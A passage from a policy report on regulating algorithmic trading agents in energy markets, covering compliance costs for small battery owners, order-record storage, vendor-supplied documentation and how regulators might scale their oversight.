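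The act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk rules in this category. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so the owner of a combined trading and safety program should check which date is in force. The date does not affect ordinary trading agents, whose duties still come mainly from REMIT.

### The burden on small traders

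Fixed compliance costs burden small firms most. If supervision, legal advice and testing cost €20,000 a year, the owner of a 5 MW battery would pay €4,000 per MW, while a company with 500 MW would pay €40 per MW. AEMC's staff warn that reporting duties could discourage new technology and reduce competition. The rules could be especially counterproductive if they led small owners to use the same few vendors, since shared software may itself weaken competition.

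But the duties differ greatly in how much work they take. Declaring algorithmic trading takes little time, and a vendor can add an identifier to every client's orders automatically. Keeping order records is also easy. An agent that changes 96 orders every minute sends 138,240 messages a day, or about 252 million in five years. At 200 bytes each, they take up about 50 gigabytes, less than many phones can store. Saving every version of a learning agent takes more care, but most of the work is still in organising the records.

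The expensive duties are those that need skilled people, such as independent testing and supervision at night. Ofgem accepts less formal arrangements in small organisations, and regulators could apply the same principle to an agent that trades little and cannot move the price. But they should not measure size by owner alone, because two hundred small batteries that run the same agent can affect the market as much as one large company.

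Vendors could take on much of the paperwork. If 200 clients each spend ten hours describing the same product, the work takes 2,000 hours. The vendor could instead write one technical description in ten hours, and each client would add only its own settings, limits and contacts. The regulator would also get consistent records, instead of each client's own interpretation of the vendor's sales material. This would require a legal duty on vendors or a condition in their contracts, because Article 5a does not bind a company that only supplies software.

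Regulators benefit from this information only if they can use it. A common product code would let them find every firm affected by a faulty update in minutes instead of contacting firms one by one. A detailed annual report from every small trader would mostly add to a backlog in which almost half the cases from 2023 are still waiting for a first decision. It makes more sense to require declarations, identifiers and basic records from everyone, and to reserve strategy reviews and independent tests for agents that trade large volumes, share widely used software or have already raised suspicion.
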